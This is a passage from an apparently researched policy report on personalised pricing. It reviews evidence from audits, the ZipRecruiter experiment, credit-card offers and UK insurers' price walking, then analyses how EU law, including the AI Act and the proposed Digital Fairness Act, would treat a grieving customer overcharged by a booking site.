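The British and French checks and the audits of the Commission's 160 sites and the German retailers support the view that individual pricing is rare. They covered many sellers, and few of them found more than small price gaps or crude differences by location and device. In 2018, the charity Citizens Advice also found little evidence of individual pricing in essential services in the UK. In *Hyperpersonalisation* (2025), the Dutch financial regulator AFM found that banks and other financial firms still did little to tailor their apps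 and websites to individuals, though they planned to do more. The AFM studied how these firms present choices, not what they charge.

Sellers also have a reason not to personalise prices, because customers who find out may leave. Instacart stopped its price tests within weeks of the study's publication, even though the tests apparently varied prices at random.

The opposing view is that personalised pricing is common but hard to see. Its best support comes from cases found without a broad audit. The shopping platform Wish stopped personalising prices in the EU only after the Dutch consumer authority intervened. Leiden Law Blog's *Personalised pricing is happening* describes this as the first case exposed by a European consumer authority. In Brazil, the travel agency Decolar was fined 7.5 million reais for charging people different prices depending on where they were starting from. The Washington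 Post's use of personal data came out through New York's disclosure law.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that personalised pricing is rare, because buyers are bad at noticing it. In an online experiment for the Commission's study, a clearer explanation raised the share of people who recognised personalised ranking from 29% to 40%, but made little difference to the share who recognised personalised prices.

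The difficulty of detecting personalised pricing is not evidence that it is common. Tinder, Wish and the Washington Post have personalised prices, but they drew attention because they did so, so they are not evidence of how many other firms do. The broad audits are a better guide to frequency. They make it unlikely that large personal differences in listed prices were widespread at ordinary European online shops at the time. However, the largest audit is eight years old, and software for personalising prices has since become cheaper and easier to buy.

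Comparisons of listed prices are a much poorer guide to discounts, because a product page can show everyone the same price whatever coupons the seller has sent out. If the coupons go to customers who seem likely to hesitate, customers whose data suggest they won't look elsewhere pay the most. The pharmacy in the FTC's example targets its coupons this way, and Instacart still openly offers personalised coupons.

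Measuring how often prices are personalised would require sellers' own records of who received which offer and why. The FTC's 2024 orders went to software suppliers, which may not know how clients use their tools. In October 2026 it sent orders to the sellers, which know how they use the tools.

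## What personalised prices have done to buyers, including vulnerable ones

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports a 2015 experiment at ZipRecruiter, an American website where employers advertise jobs. The company let two economists vary its prices at random and then personalise them. ZipRecruiter's paying customers are businesses, so the experiment is not direct evidence about consumers, but it is a rare test of personalised prices on real buyers.

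### A price experiment at a recruitment site

ZipRecruiter's experiments covered small firms, typically with fewer than 50 employees, that wanted to fill one to three jobs. It had been charging them $99 a month. For about a month from late August 2015, it showed each of 7,867 new prospects a price picked at random from ten between $19 and $399. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 cut sign-ups by only a quarter. An extra customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing to serve, so it could have made far more money by charging more.

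Before seeing a price, each prospect filled in a form about the business and the job, including the job's state, category and whether it came with medical benefits. Dubé and Misra turned 12 of these answers into 133 yes-or-no variables. They trained a model to estimate how each variable affected a prospect's chance of buying and sensitivity to price, using a method that discards variables adding little. They repeated the estimate 100 times on reweighted samples to see how uncertain it was. Each prospect's personalised price was the one with the highest expected profit across all 100 versions.

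The table shows the model's estimates per prospect, counting those who did not buy.

| Pricing | Monthly price | Share who buy | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best uniform price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalised | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalised, capped at $499 | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Without a cap, personalised prices raised ZipRecruiter's profit by 19% and lowered consumer surplus by 25%. Buyers lost about three times as much as the company gained. Yet 63% of prospective customers faced a price below $327, and the losses fell on the minority who faced the highest prices, some above $1,000.

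ZipRecruiter's managers were unwilling to charge anyone more than $499. With that cap, profit still rose by 8% and consumer surplus fell by only 2%. Profit and consumer surplus together rose slightly because more potential customers bought.

The 25% loss is much less certain than the gain in profit. Only 12% of prospects buy, so a surplus of $95 per prospect is almost $800 per buyer. The average buyer would therefore have been willing to pay over $1,100 a month, nearly three times the highest price in the experiment. Nobody was offered such a price, so that figure comes from the assumed shape of the demand curve. The estimated effect of the capped prices is more reliable, because most of those prices are within the range ZipRecruiter tested.

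Because a model can fit old data well and still fail on new customers, ZipRecruiter ran a second experiment that autumn. It randomly assigned about 5,300 new prospects to a price of $99, a price of $249 or a personalised price of up to $499. Average revenue per prospect was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalised prices, close to the model's predictions. Personalised prices clearly brought in more revenue than the $99 price. Their 10% lead over the $249 price is less certain, because a difference that large would occur about 7% of the time if the two were equally profitable (p = 0.069). The experiment measured sales and revenue, but surplus still had to be estimated with the model.

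Whether buyers gained depends on the uniform price used for comparison. Every personalised price in the first sample was above ZipRecruiter's old price of $99, so nobody gained relative to that. The company raised its standard price to $249 soon after the first experiment and kept it there for years. Compared with a uniform price of $249, the capped personalised prices lowered consumer surplus by 11%.

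The customers who faced higher prices tended to be larger (about 20 employees, compared with 10 for the others) and to offer their staff more benefits. If the smaller firms were also the poorer ones, personalised pricing shifted some of the cost to firms that could more easily pay it. Dubé and Misra find that it can even score higher than the $327 price on welfare measures that give extra weight to the buyers with the least surplus. But the form had no question about how desperate a firm was to fill the job, and in the model the value a firm gets is simply whatever it would pay.

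Withholding data from the seller did not reliably help buyers. Dubé and Misra simulated prices based on only some of the answers buyers gave ZipRecruiter. Consumer surplus was always lower than with the best uniform price, and in several cases lower than when ZipRecruiter used all the answers.

Browsing histories may be more valuable to a seller than standard personal details. Shiller (2020) combined an economic model with machine learning to simulate personalised prices for Netflix. Prices based on demographics alone raised profit by 0.25%, while prices based on web browsing raised it by 12.99%. A rule that barred sellers from using age or income but not browsing data would therefore have little effect on a seller like this one. Shiller also simulated two rules against price gouging, which brought buyers modest gains at best. These simulations cannot show how subscribers would have reacted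 to learning that prices were personalised, or whether the people paying more were vulnerable.

### When customers also differ in cost

ZipRecruiter spends about the same amount to serve each employer, so differences in its prices could only reflect willingness to pay. Lenders' and insurers' prices also reflect risk, and pricing for risk has its own effects on fairness. *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* (2020) notes that better predictions can widen access to credit while making prices vary more among minority borrowers.

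Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?*, looked for signs that card companies also charge more to people who are unlikely to read the small print. They studied more than 1.3 million American credit card offers. According to Agarwal (2017), who discussed the paper at a conference, these were letters sent to a representative set of households between 1999 and 2011. Card companies offered less-educated households lower introductory interest rates but higher fees for paying late or exceeding the credit limit. The companies also used position, font size and wording to make the unattractive terms harder to notice. They offered cards that earn air miles mainly to the most-educated households, and relied much less on late and over-limit fees for those cards.

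Less-educated customers might also be riskier, which could explain the higher fees. To check this, Ru and Schoar used increases in state unemployment insurance, which make people safer to lend to by supporting them if they lose their jobs. Card companies relied on the fees more after such increases, when they should have relied on them less if the fees only covered risk. According to a 2016 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, banks also used more hidden features when their own funding became more expensive, so costs still played some part.

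This is the pattern we would expect from Heidhues and Kőszegi's model of naive bank customers, but the letters show only what the companies offered, not who took the cards or paid the fees. Education is also only a rough guide to naivety, since many people who left school early never miss a payment.

In *Behavioral Cross-Selling*, Robinson, Russel and Shi (2025) used data from a major American credit bureau to study credit cards issued in partnership with shops. These cards held 17% of the balances in their sample but accounted for 45% of the missed minimum payments, which trigger late fees. They argue that shops use their access to customers to sell products that profit from inattention and forgetfulness, and that a shortage of cash cannot fully explain the pattern. However, the study covers who makes costly mistakes on one type of card, and the pattern could arise without shops tailoring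 prices to those customers.

### Loyal customers of UK insurers

The fullest evidence on vulnerable consumers comes from *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), an interim report on home and motor insurance by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. The FCA combined insurers' records with a survey that asked customers about their health, finances and recent life events.

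Insurers first estimated how much a customer was likely to claim, then added their own running costs and a margin. All but one of the firms in the FCA's sample varied this margin between customers, and most took account of how likely a customer was to switch or accept a higher price. Their models used from under 50 to over 400 pieces of data. These included information related to risk, such as whether a home has a smoke detector, but also the customer's browser, the time of day and where they shopped.

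The main result was price walking, or raising a customer's price at each renewal. Insurers attracted new customers with discounted prices, sometimes below cost, and later aimed the largest increases at the customers least likely to leave.

To separate this from risk, the FCA's technical annex, *General Insurance Pricing Practices Market Study* (2019), measured each customer's margin as

(premium − expected claims cost) ÷ premium

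If an insurer expects two customers to claim £76 each but charges one £100 and the other £150, its margins are 24% and 49%, and risk cannot explain the difference. The measure is imperfect because the margin also has to cover marketing and administration, and some customers cost more to serve, such as those who always telephone instead of using the website.

The FCA applied this measure to millions of policy records from 24 firms for 2014 to 2018. How long a customer had stayed mattered more than any other factor it examined. Home insurance customers who had stayed for more than ten years paid margins 32 percentage points higher than otherwise similar new customers. In motor insurance, the difference was 24 points.

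About six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018, which the FCA defined as at least 50% above the market average for their risk. If they had paid the average, they would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each. The insurers kept only part of the extra money. The FCA found no evidence of excessive profits and estimated that firms spent £2.3 billion a year on attracting new business. Loyal customers were largely paying for other people's discounts, much as naive customers pay for everyone's bonus in the model of competing banks.

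### Whether vulnerable people paid more

One in three of the surveyed customers who paid high prices showed at least one sign of vulnerability, according to the FCA's interim report. That figure means little without the share among everyone else, and the annex found that vulnerable people were not over-represented among those paying high margins. They did pay higher margins on average, however, as the FCA's survey data show:

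| Customers | Average home insurance margin | Average motor insurance margin |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone surveyed | 31% | 22% |
| At least one sign of vulnerability | 35% | 23% |
| Little ability to withstand a shock | 44% | 26% |
| Low financial knowledge or confidence | 42% | 29% |
| Health condition that limits daily life | 38% | 24% |
| Major life event, such as bereavement | 34% | 22% |

The two findings are compatible because a customer who pays a mid-range margin instead of getting a new customer's discount raises the average for their group without crossing the threshold for a high price. Most insurers had also put limits on their pricing to protect potentially vulnerable people, for example by no longer adjusting margins for customers above a certain age. These limits may have kept some potentially vulnerable people out of the highest-paying group.

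The groups in the table also differ in other ways, such as how long they had been customers, so the averages do not show that vulnerability caused the higher margins. For instance, older people were more likely to pay high margins, but the FCA thought this was probably because they had stayed longer.

The evidence from postcodes is weaker still. Home insurance customers in deprived areas paid margins about three percentage points higher than others, but the difference largely disappeared once the FCA allowed for the size of the expected claim. Policies with small expected claims tend to have high percentage margins wherever the customer lives. In motor insurance, a difference of two percentage points appeared only after the same adjustment. The FCA described overcharged loyal customers as "often vulnerable" in a 2025 press release, which goes further than its own analysis supports.

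The survey found clearer differences in what people knew and how they shopped. About 30% of home insurance customers with high margins said they knew little about insurance, compared with 21% on average. As few as 45% were very comfortable buying financial products online, compared with 66% on average. But about 20% thought they could find a better deal but that it wasn't worth the hassle, compared with 12% on average. The high payers therefore included people like the bewildered elderly customer discussed earlier, as well as people like the careless buyer.

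Price walking did not seem to make insurance more affordable either. If it had, people on low incomes should have paid lower margins. The FCA found no sign of this, and among buyers of combined buildings and contents cover, those with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins than those with higher incomes. Few customers would have given up insurance over the price, so cheaper offers had little scope to bring in new buyers. However, the analysis covered only people who already had insurance, so it could have missed some who had been priced out.

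### After the ban on price walking

Since 1 January 2022, the FCA has barred home and motor insurers from quoting a renewal price above the equivalent price for a new customer. The new-customer price is the reference price because it is what the insurer would charge the same person if it ignored how long they had been a customer. Insurers must also let customers cancel automatic renewal through any channel they could have used to buy the policy. Previously, some insurers sold policies online but required customers to phone to cancel automatic renewal.

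*An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) compared average prices before and after the rule, using data from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers.

| | New customers | Existing customers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, 2019–2021 | £176.64 | £272.02 | Existing paid £95.38 more |
| Home, 2022 to early 2024 | £222.36 | £271.53 | Existing paid £49.17 more |
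| Motor, 2019–2021 | £458.24 | £437.48 | New paid £20.76 more |
| Motor, 2022 to early 2024 | £569.38 | £460.19 | New paid £109.19 more |

In home insurance, the gap between new and existing customers almost halved. Existing customers paid about the same as before, despite high inflation, while new customers lost some of their discounts. Differences in risk help explain the motor figures. Long-standing motor customers tend to be safer drivers and should pay less than new ones, but before the rule they paid almost as much. After 2022, margins in both markets still rose the longer customers stayed, but much less steeply than before.

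These averages cannot isolate the rule's effect, because repair costs were rising sharply and the pandemic had distorted the earlier prices. Chan and colleagues therefore compared policies that insurers had price-walked heavily with those they had price-walked little or not at all. Prices in the two groups had moved in parallel before the rule, so a later divergence could be attributed to the rule. They estimate that it lowered the average motor premium by £6.63, or a little over 1%, with a plausible range of £0.68 to £12.59. Over ten years, that would save drivers about £1.6 billion. They found no statistically significant effect on average home insurance prices.

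The rule applied to every policy, so the study had no unaffected group to compare against. Because insurers compete for the same customers, the rule may also have changed prices for policies that had never been price-walked, in which case the estimate could be too high or too low.

An average also doesn't show that loyal customers gained at the expense of people who used to switch every year for a discount. Chan and colleagues could not observe switching directly, but they found that departures from insurers fell among long-standing customers and rose among newer ones. Long-standing customers may have had less reason to leave once their prices were fairer, though the figures also count people who stopped buying insurance.

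The data describe policies but not the people who hold them, so they do not show whether vulnerable people gained overall. Those who gained may include people who could not shop around and wealthy people who never bothered to, while those who lost may include keen bargain hunters and people on tight budgets who had relied on introductory offers.

Insurers may have made up some of the lost income by offering less cover. The number of basic "essentials" car policies on one comparison site almost tripled after the rule took effect. The consumer group Fairer Finance thinks the rule sped up the move to more basic cover, and finds it strange that the FCA has distanced itself from the idea. Chan and colleagues found no drop in the features in the policies they sampled, but they acknowledge that a quarter of the firms sampled sold no essentials policies. Rising living costs may also have increased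 demand for cheaper cover.

An insurer can also try to get around the rule by launching a new brand with low prices, raising them for everyone once it has enough customers, and then starting again with another brand. The FCA's supervisors investigated firms whose margins still rose the longer customers stayed, and mostly found technical errors or explanations they accepted. One explanation was that people who give little thought to price when they first buy a policy are also more likely to renew it. The rule lets insurers charge such groups different margins. So an insurer may still charge more to someone whose data suggest they won't compare prices, provided it would charge a new customer with the same data just as much.

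## How EU law protects vulnerable consumers from personalised prices

The FCA's rule covers home and motor insurance in the UK, and the EU has no general equivalent. Sellers in the EU can set their own prices and personalise them. A buyer who has paid more because of distress must rely on laws written mainly to address misleading advertising, high-pressure selling and the misuse of personal data. The Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would add a ban aimed at such prices.

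An invented case shows what each law can do. Marta's father has died, and she books a hotel room online for the night before the funeral. The booking site would charge her €120 based on her dates and length of stay, so this is her reference price. But its software also uses her browsing history, which includes several funeral directors and no rival hotel sites, and quotes her €180. She sees the price and pays it.

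### Unfair practices and the average consumer

The main EU law on selling to consumers is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD). It blacklists practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end, but the blacklist doesn't mention personalised prices. The directive also bans misleading and aggressive practices. Any other practice is unfair only if it fails a general test in Article 5(2).

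Under the general test, an authority has to show that the trader breached professional diligence and that the practice is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect, judged by honest market practice and good faith.

An authority could argue that an honest hotelier would not charge people more because they are grieving. The booking site would reply that, under the Commission's 2021 guidance on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), traders may set prices freely as long as they properly inform consumers about the price and how it is calculated.

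Distortion is harder to show, because the practice must appreciably impair a consumer's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A false warning that only one room is left does this. Marta, however, knew the price and would also have booked the room at €120, so the site charged her more without steering her into the purchase.

Her best reply is that a decision about a purchase includes its terms, and that without her grief she would have looked elsewhere and paid less. But the directive covers impairment caused by the trader's practice, and the site did not cause her grief. It did hide the reason for the price, so she has a stronger case against the secrecy than against the extra €60.

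Authorities normally judge distortion by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The EU's Court of Justice developed this test in the 1990s, and national courts apply it using their own judgement, without needing a survey. The average consumer might well have compared hotels before paying €180, so the test does not suit someone who was in no state to do so.

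If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the yardstick becomes the average member of that group. Article 5(3) adds a rule for practices that a trader may not have aimed at anyone. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group, whose members are particularly vulnerable to it because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. The trader must also have been in a position to foresee this. The authority then judges the practice by its effect on the average member of the group. (UK law started from the same text and has since diverged.)

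Article 5(3) changes which consumer a practice is judged against, but does not ban anything by itself. An authority that relied on it would still have to prove distortion and a breach of professional diligence. Grief is also not an infirmity, an age or a form of credulity in the ordinary sense, and those are the three grounds the article lists. The 2021 guidance treats them as examples and says that vulnerability can depend on context, and that a highly personalised practice can even be judged against the single person it was aimed at. That reading would help Marta, but the guidance does not bind courts.

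### Biased decisions and Compass Banca

In 2024 the Court of Justice had to decide, at an Italian court's request, whether the average consumer is the rational chooser of economics textbooks or a person whose judgement has the usual limits. The Italian competition authority had fined the lender Compass Banca €4.7 million for offering personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The insurance was optional, but the authority thought Compass's presentation of the two products could lead borrowers to believe they needed the policy to get the loan.

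In C-646/22, the Court kept the reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect consumer as its standard, but held that cognitive biases can still impair such a person's decisions. An authority must show that the practice was likely, in the particular circumstances, to materially distort a reasonably careful consumer's behaviour. The existence of a bias is not enough. Selling loans and insurance together is therefore not always unfair. If an authority finds that it is unfair, it may require a pause between signing the two contracts, unless a less restrictive measure would work as well.

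The ruling matters most for the misperceptions discussed earlier. If a bank presents overdraft fees in a way that leads ordinary customers to underestimate them, an authority can use behavioural evidence without first proving that those customers belong to a vulnerable group. The ruling helps Marta less, since no bias made her misjudge the €180.

### Taking advantage of misfortune

The UCPD's rules on aggressive practices come closer to her complaint. A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, leading them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, with or without physical force.

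Article 9 lists factors that help to identify aggressive practices. One factor, in Article 9(c), is whether the trader exploits a specific misfortune, or a circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement, to influence the consumer's decision. The trader must be aware of the misfortune or circumstance.

A death in the family is clearly a misfortune. The Commission's guidance also warns that using information about people's vulnerabilities for commercial purposes could amount to undue influence, such as when a lender knows a consumer has been unable to pay debts and targets them with credit offers designed to exploit the situation.

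But the lender in that example is trying to persuade someone to borrow. The hotel site put no pressure on Marta to book, and raising the price gave her a reason not to. An authority would have to argue that quoting a high price to someone in no state to look elsewhere is itself pressure. It could argue this, but that stretches the definition. The argument is weaker still for the passenger on the way to hospital, who may be thinking clearly but have no time.

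National contract law, which the UCPD does not affect, offers a different route in some countries. For example, section 138 of the German Civil Code makes a deal void if one side exploits the other's predicament or poor judgement to get something conspicuously out of proportion to what it gives. As a rule of thumb, German courts look for a price of about double the market value, so Marta, who paid 50% more than her reference price, would probably lose. The EU's directive on unfair contract terms doesn't help, because its fairness test doesn't cover a price that the trader has stated in plain language.

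### What the seller has to disclose

Since May 2022, the Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell consumers, before they buy, when automated decision-making has personalised the price. Dynamic prices are exempt unless they are also personalised. The seller doesn't have to reveal which data it used, or whether the price is higher or lower than other people's. A seller could therefore comply by stating that the price "was personalised", without telling Marta that she was paying €60 extra because of a funeral.

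Marta has her strongest claim under current law if the site did not tell her that the price was personalised. Information that EU law requires a trader to provide is material under the UCPD, and leaving it out is a misleading omission if doing so is likely to change the average consumer's decision. Many people would check another hotel if they knew the price had been set for them personally. Consumers harmed by unfair practices must have access to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction, so Marta might recover some of her money.

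This claim has the same weakness as the disclosure test for exploitation. If the site had the last free room in town, Marta would have paid €180 even with a full explanation, so a court could find that the omission made no difference. Disclosure may achieve little even when buyers have alternatives. In the experiment for the Commission's 2018 study, a clearer notice barely raised the share of people who recognised a personalised price.

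The duty also does not apply to passenger transport or healthcare. It therefore does not cover a flight to a funeral or a taxi to a hospital, which are among the purchases people are most likely to be desperate to make.

In 2024, after an investigation led by the Dutch and Swedish consumer authorities, Tinder promised to tell users that their discounts were personalised automatically and why they were getting them. It also promised not to base prices on age without clearly telling users beforehand. Enforcing the disclosure duty therefore led Tinder to promise a reason as well as the basic notice, but it did not stop Tinder from personalising prices.

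### Automated decisions and personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Using a consumer's browsing history to predict what they will pay is clearly profiling. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

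The booking site's price is certainly automated, but an extra €60 may not be a significant enough effect. Guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities give the example of prices so high that they effectively bar someone from a product. The guidelines also cover practices that have little effect on most people but can significantly affect vulnerable people, such as repeatedly advertising expensive loans to someone in financial difficulty. Marta got her room, so she does not fit the first example. Her case would be much stronger if she had missed the funeral because she could not afford the room.

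Even when Article 22 applies, a seller may use an automated decision if the buyer explicitly consents or if the decision is necessary for the contract. Necessity would be hard to prove, because the site could have sold the room at €120 without reading anyone's browsing history. Buyers who consent can demand that a human review the decision. But Heidhues and Kőszegi's work suggests that people may consent too readily when they don't expect a firm to use their data against them.

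Other parts of the GDPR may restrict the site more. The site needs a lawful basis for using the browsing history, and it may not collect more data than its purpose requires. Health data have extra protection, which the Court of Justice extended in 2022 to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. If the software inferred that a guest was booking near a hospital for their own cancer treatment, the site would need a special justification, usually explicit consent. Marta's browsing is about somebody else's death, so it may not count as data about her health.

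### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or just its effect, so a firm can break the rule without intending to. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

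A model trained on sales data to predict what people will pay very likely counts as an AI system. The other conditions are harder to meet. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a specific economic situation can be temporary, as with over-indebtedness, but troubles that anybody may experience, such as loneliness, are excluded. Bereavement would seem to be excluded too.

The harm must also be significant. Under the guidelines, financial harm can count, and its significance depends on its severity, its duration, how easily it can be reversed and how vulnerable the victims are. An overcharge of €60 on one hotel room is probably not significant, but repeated overcharges to someone deep in debt might be. The ban also applies only where behaviour is distorted, which raises the same difficulty as under the UCPD. It is better suited to an AI system that pushes ruinous loans on people in poverty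 than to one that adds a surcharge to something they were going to buy anyway.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

Marta's case is weak under most of these laws, either because she would have made the same decision anyway or because €60 is too little. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued in the consultation on the DFA that existing EU law already addressed the harms in question. The weakness of Marta's case counts against that argument.

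The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the UCPD with a regulation, which applies directly, without 27 national versions. It would keep the substance of the general test and of the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and add a chapter of specific rules for digital markets.

One change is to Article 5(3), which sets out who counts as vulnerable. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new wording replaces mental or physical infirmity with "disability", keeps age and credulity, and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", a phrase taken from Article 9(c). Today, such a misfortune only helps to show that a practice is aggressive. Under the new wording, it would also help to decide whose reactions an authority should consider.

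The new definition covers people whose ability to choose well is impaired, but it still leaves out many who lack a good alternative. Marta would qualify if grief had impaired her judgement. The hospital passenger might not qualify if he was thinking clearly, and Staples' customers who had no rival shop nearby would not.

Article 13 prohibits personalised pricing based on profiling if it is "reasonably likely to cause harm" and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Under Article 5(4)(c), a breach of any rule in the new chapter is automatically unfair, so an authority would not have to prove that the price had distorted Marta's decision, which is the weakest point in her case under the UCPD.

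Article 13, unlike the AI Act, doesn't require the harm to be significant, so €60 might be enough. But the article doesn't specify what a price should be compared with. The pensioner in the earlier example, who struggled to compare prices, paid £20 more than her reference price but £10 less than the uniform price. If only the uniform price counts, a seller could keep charging her more because of that difficulty. The reference price better fits the article's aim, since it isolates what the seller gained from her vulnerability.

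Article 13 requires harm, so a shop could still use profiling to offer ordinary discounts to pensioners or students. BEUC had asked for more. It wanted to ban all personalised prices except reductions, and any personalisation that exploits vulnerability. The ban on personalised prices would protect Marta without anyone having to prove that she was grieving or that the site knew, but it would also protect rich buyers who are merely careless.

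BEUC nevertheless backed the DFA. The day before the proposal was published, BEUC's director general called for "clear redlines" where websites are designed to exploit vulnerabilities (*EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, 2026). Article 13 draws a less clear line because it depends on both harm and knowledge.

The new chapter restricts advertising less than prices. Article 12 would ban advertising to minors based on profiling and advertising to anyone based on sensitive data such as health. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not. A site barred from charging Marta more might therefore still use her browsing history to show her more expensive hotels, unless this breached another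 rule. Article 10, for example, would prohibit online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their behaviour.

### Whether everyone is vulnerable

The DFA keeps the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers, which several critics wanted to weaken or drop. BEUC had proposed redefining the average consumer to reflect that anyone can be vulnerable online. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Gesetz zur digitalen Fairness* that two members of the European Parliament made similar points shortly before the DFA proposal came out. One of them, Christel Schaldemose, said that most people can be deceived online and that everyone is at risk.

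Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) is an adviser to European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, she argues, like Helberger and colleagues, that anyone can become vulnerable online and that companies look for people's weaknesses. Her broader complaint is that the DFA still leaves users to do too much to protect themselves.

The law firm Osborne Clarke disagrees, arguing that the existing yardsticks are flexible enough to suit different contexts and that new ones could leave courts and traders unsure which applies. Compass Banca lends this some support, because the Court accepted that the average consumer's decisions can be biased but didn't change the definition of the average consumer.

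The new Article 5(3) is a compromise. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome its recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category such as the old or the disabled. They think it writes an existing interpretation of the UCPD into law, which would matter to Marta because courts can ignore guidance. They postpone judgement on whether the DFA protects consumers well enough from personalised prices.

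A wider definition of the average consumer would have a limited effect on personalised pricing, because under the general test an authority would still have to show that the price distorted a decision, however weak it assumed the consumer to be. A ban like Article 13 doesn't require that proof, but it needs a way to identify the buyers it protects, unless it covers all buyers, as BEUC's rule would.

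### What a trader knows

Article 13 applies only if the trader "knows". A hotel clerk who hears about the funeral and adds €60 knows that Marta is grieving. The booking site's software, however, uses her browsing history to predict how likely she is to pay each price, and may do so without ever identifying or recording that she is grieving.

The laws set different standards for what the trader must know. The table applies them to two versions of the booking site. In the first, a field in Marta's customer profile marks her as probably bereaved. In the second, the model predicts only that she will pay.

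| Rule | Standard | Her profile labels her bereaved | The model predicts only that she will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCPD, Article 5(3) | The trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the group's vulnerability | Met | Met if a reasonable check would have revealed it |
| UCPD, Article 9(c) | The trader is aware of the misfortune | Probably met | Probably not met |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | No knowledge needed if the system has the harmful effect | Not needed | Not needed |
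| DFA, Article 13 | The trader knows with reasonable certainty that the buyer is a minor or vulnerable | Met if the label is reliable | Probably not met |

A label should count as knowledge even if no employee ever reads it. Otherwise a company could avoid Article 13 by letting software handle the files. The second version is harder because a high predicted chance of buying does not mean that the buyer is vulnerable. The model might make the same prediction for a rich guest who never compares prices. One could argue that whatever the model has learned counts as the site's knowledge, since the site chose the data, runs the model and keeps the €60, but the model may not have learned that the buyer is vulnerable.

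Group figures don't solve this either. Suppose the site finds that 300 of the 1,000 guests who are quoted its highest prices are bereaved or in similar distress, compared with 30 in every 1,000 guests overall. The site then knows that its highest prices fall heavily on people in distress, but the chance that any one of those 1,000 guests is in distress is only 30%, well short of reasonable certainty. Read literally, Article 13 would let the site go on charging all 1,000 its highest prices.

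The phrase "reasonable certainty" comes from Article 28(2) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Osborne Clarke explains that the article bars platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), published by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, recommended the same threshold for adverts to minors under the DFA. The threshold works tolerably well for age because everyone has a date of birth and many sites ask for it, but there is no similar record of grief, which can begin or fade between one purchase and the next.

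Article 13 also exempts traders from having to process additional personal data to find out whether a consumer is vulnerable. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog concludes that this clause and the reasonable-certainty threshold make the ban narrower than headlines suggested. The clause clearly excuses a shop from asking customers about their health, but it is less clear whether it excuses a seller from examining data it already holds. The booking site could argue that working out who is bereaved would create new personal data, even though the site uses the same browsing history to set the price.

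Together, the threshold and the clause give sellers a reason not to label anything. If the site deleted the bereavement field and trained its model to set prices directly from browsing history, it could charge Marta the same €180 with less legal risk. Article 29 might address this, since Sibony and colleagues' summary describes it as an outright ban on conduct that undermines compliance with the new chapter. An authority could use it against a seller that had removed its labels to avoid knowing who was vulnerable, but much less easily against one that had never had labels, as is normal for software trained only to predict sales.

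By contrast, industry groups worry that the DFA will make firms learn too much about their customers. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, calls the expanded definition of vulnerability "vague, dynamic, and subjective". It fears that firms will have to monitor users for signs of addiction or financial distress to foresee vulnerability, and that this will conflict with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, under which firms should use no more personal data than they need. CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, had raised the same conflict in May.

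The objection has some force for a small shop that holds little data, and the exemption from further data processing is in Articles 12 and 13, not in Article 5(3), which is the provision that concerns CCIA. But traders have had to consider foreseeable vulnerability since the UCPD's rules took effect in December 2007, so only the list of circumstances is new. The objection is also weaker for a firm that already collects browsing histories to set prices. Such a firm can reduce both risks by no longer using those data in its pricing. If it wants to keep using them, it can study a sample of willing customers, much as the FCA did with its survey, without keeping a record of every customer's personal difficulties.

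A standard based on what a trader could reasonably foresee would suit pricing software better than one based on what the trader actually knows. It would cover the site that found 300 distressed guests in its top group, and one that could easily have found them but chose not to look. But a firm could not be sure in advance how much checking would be enough.

### When software does the buying

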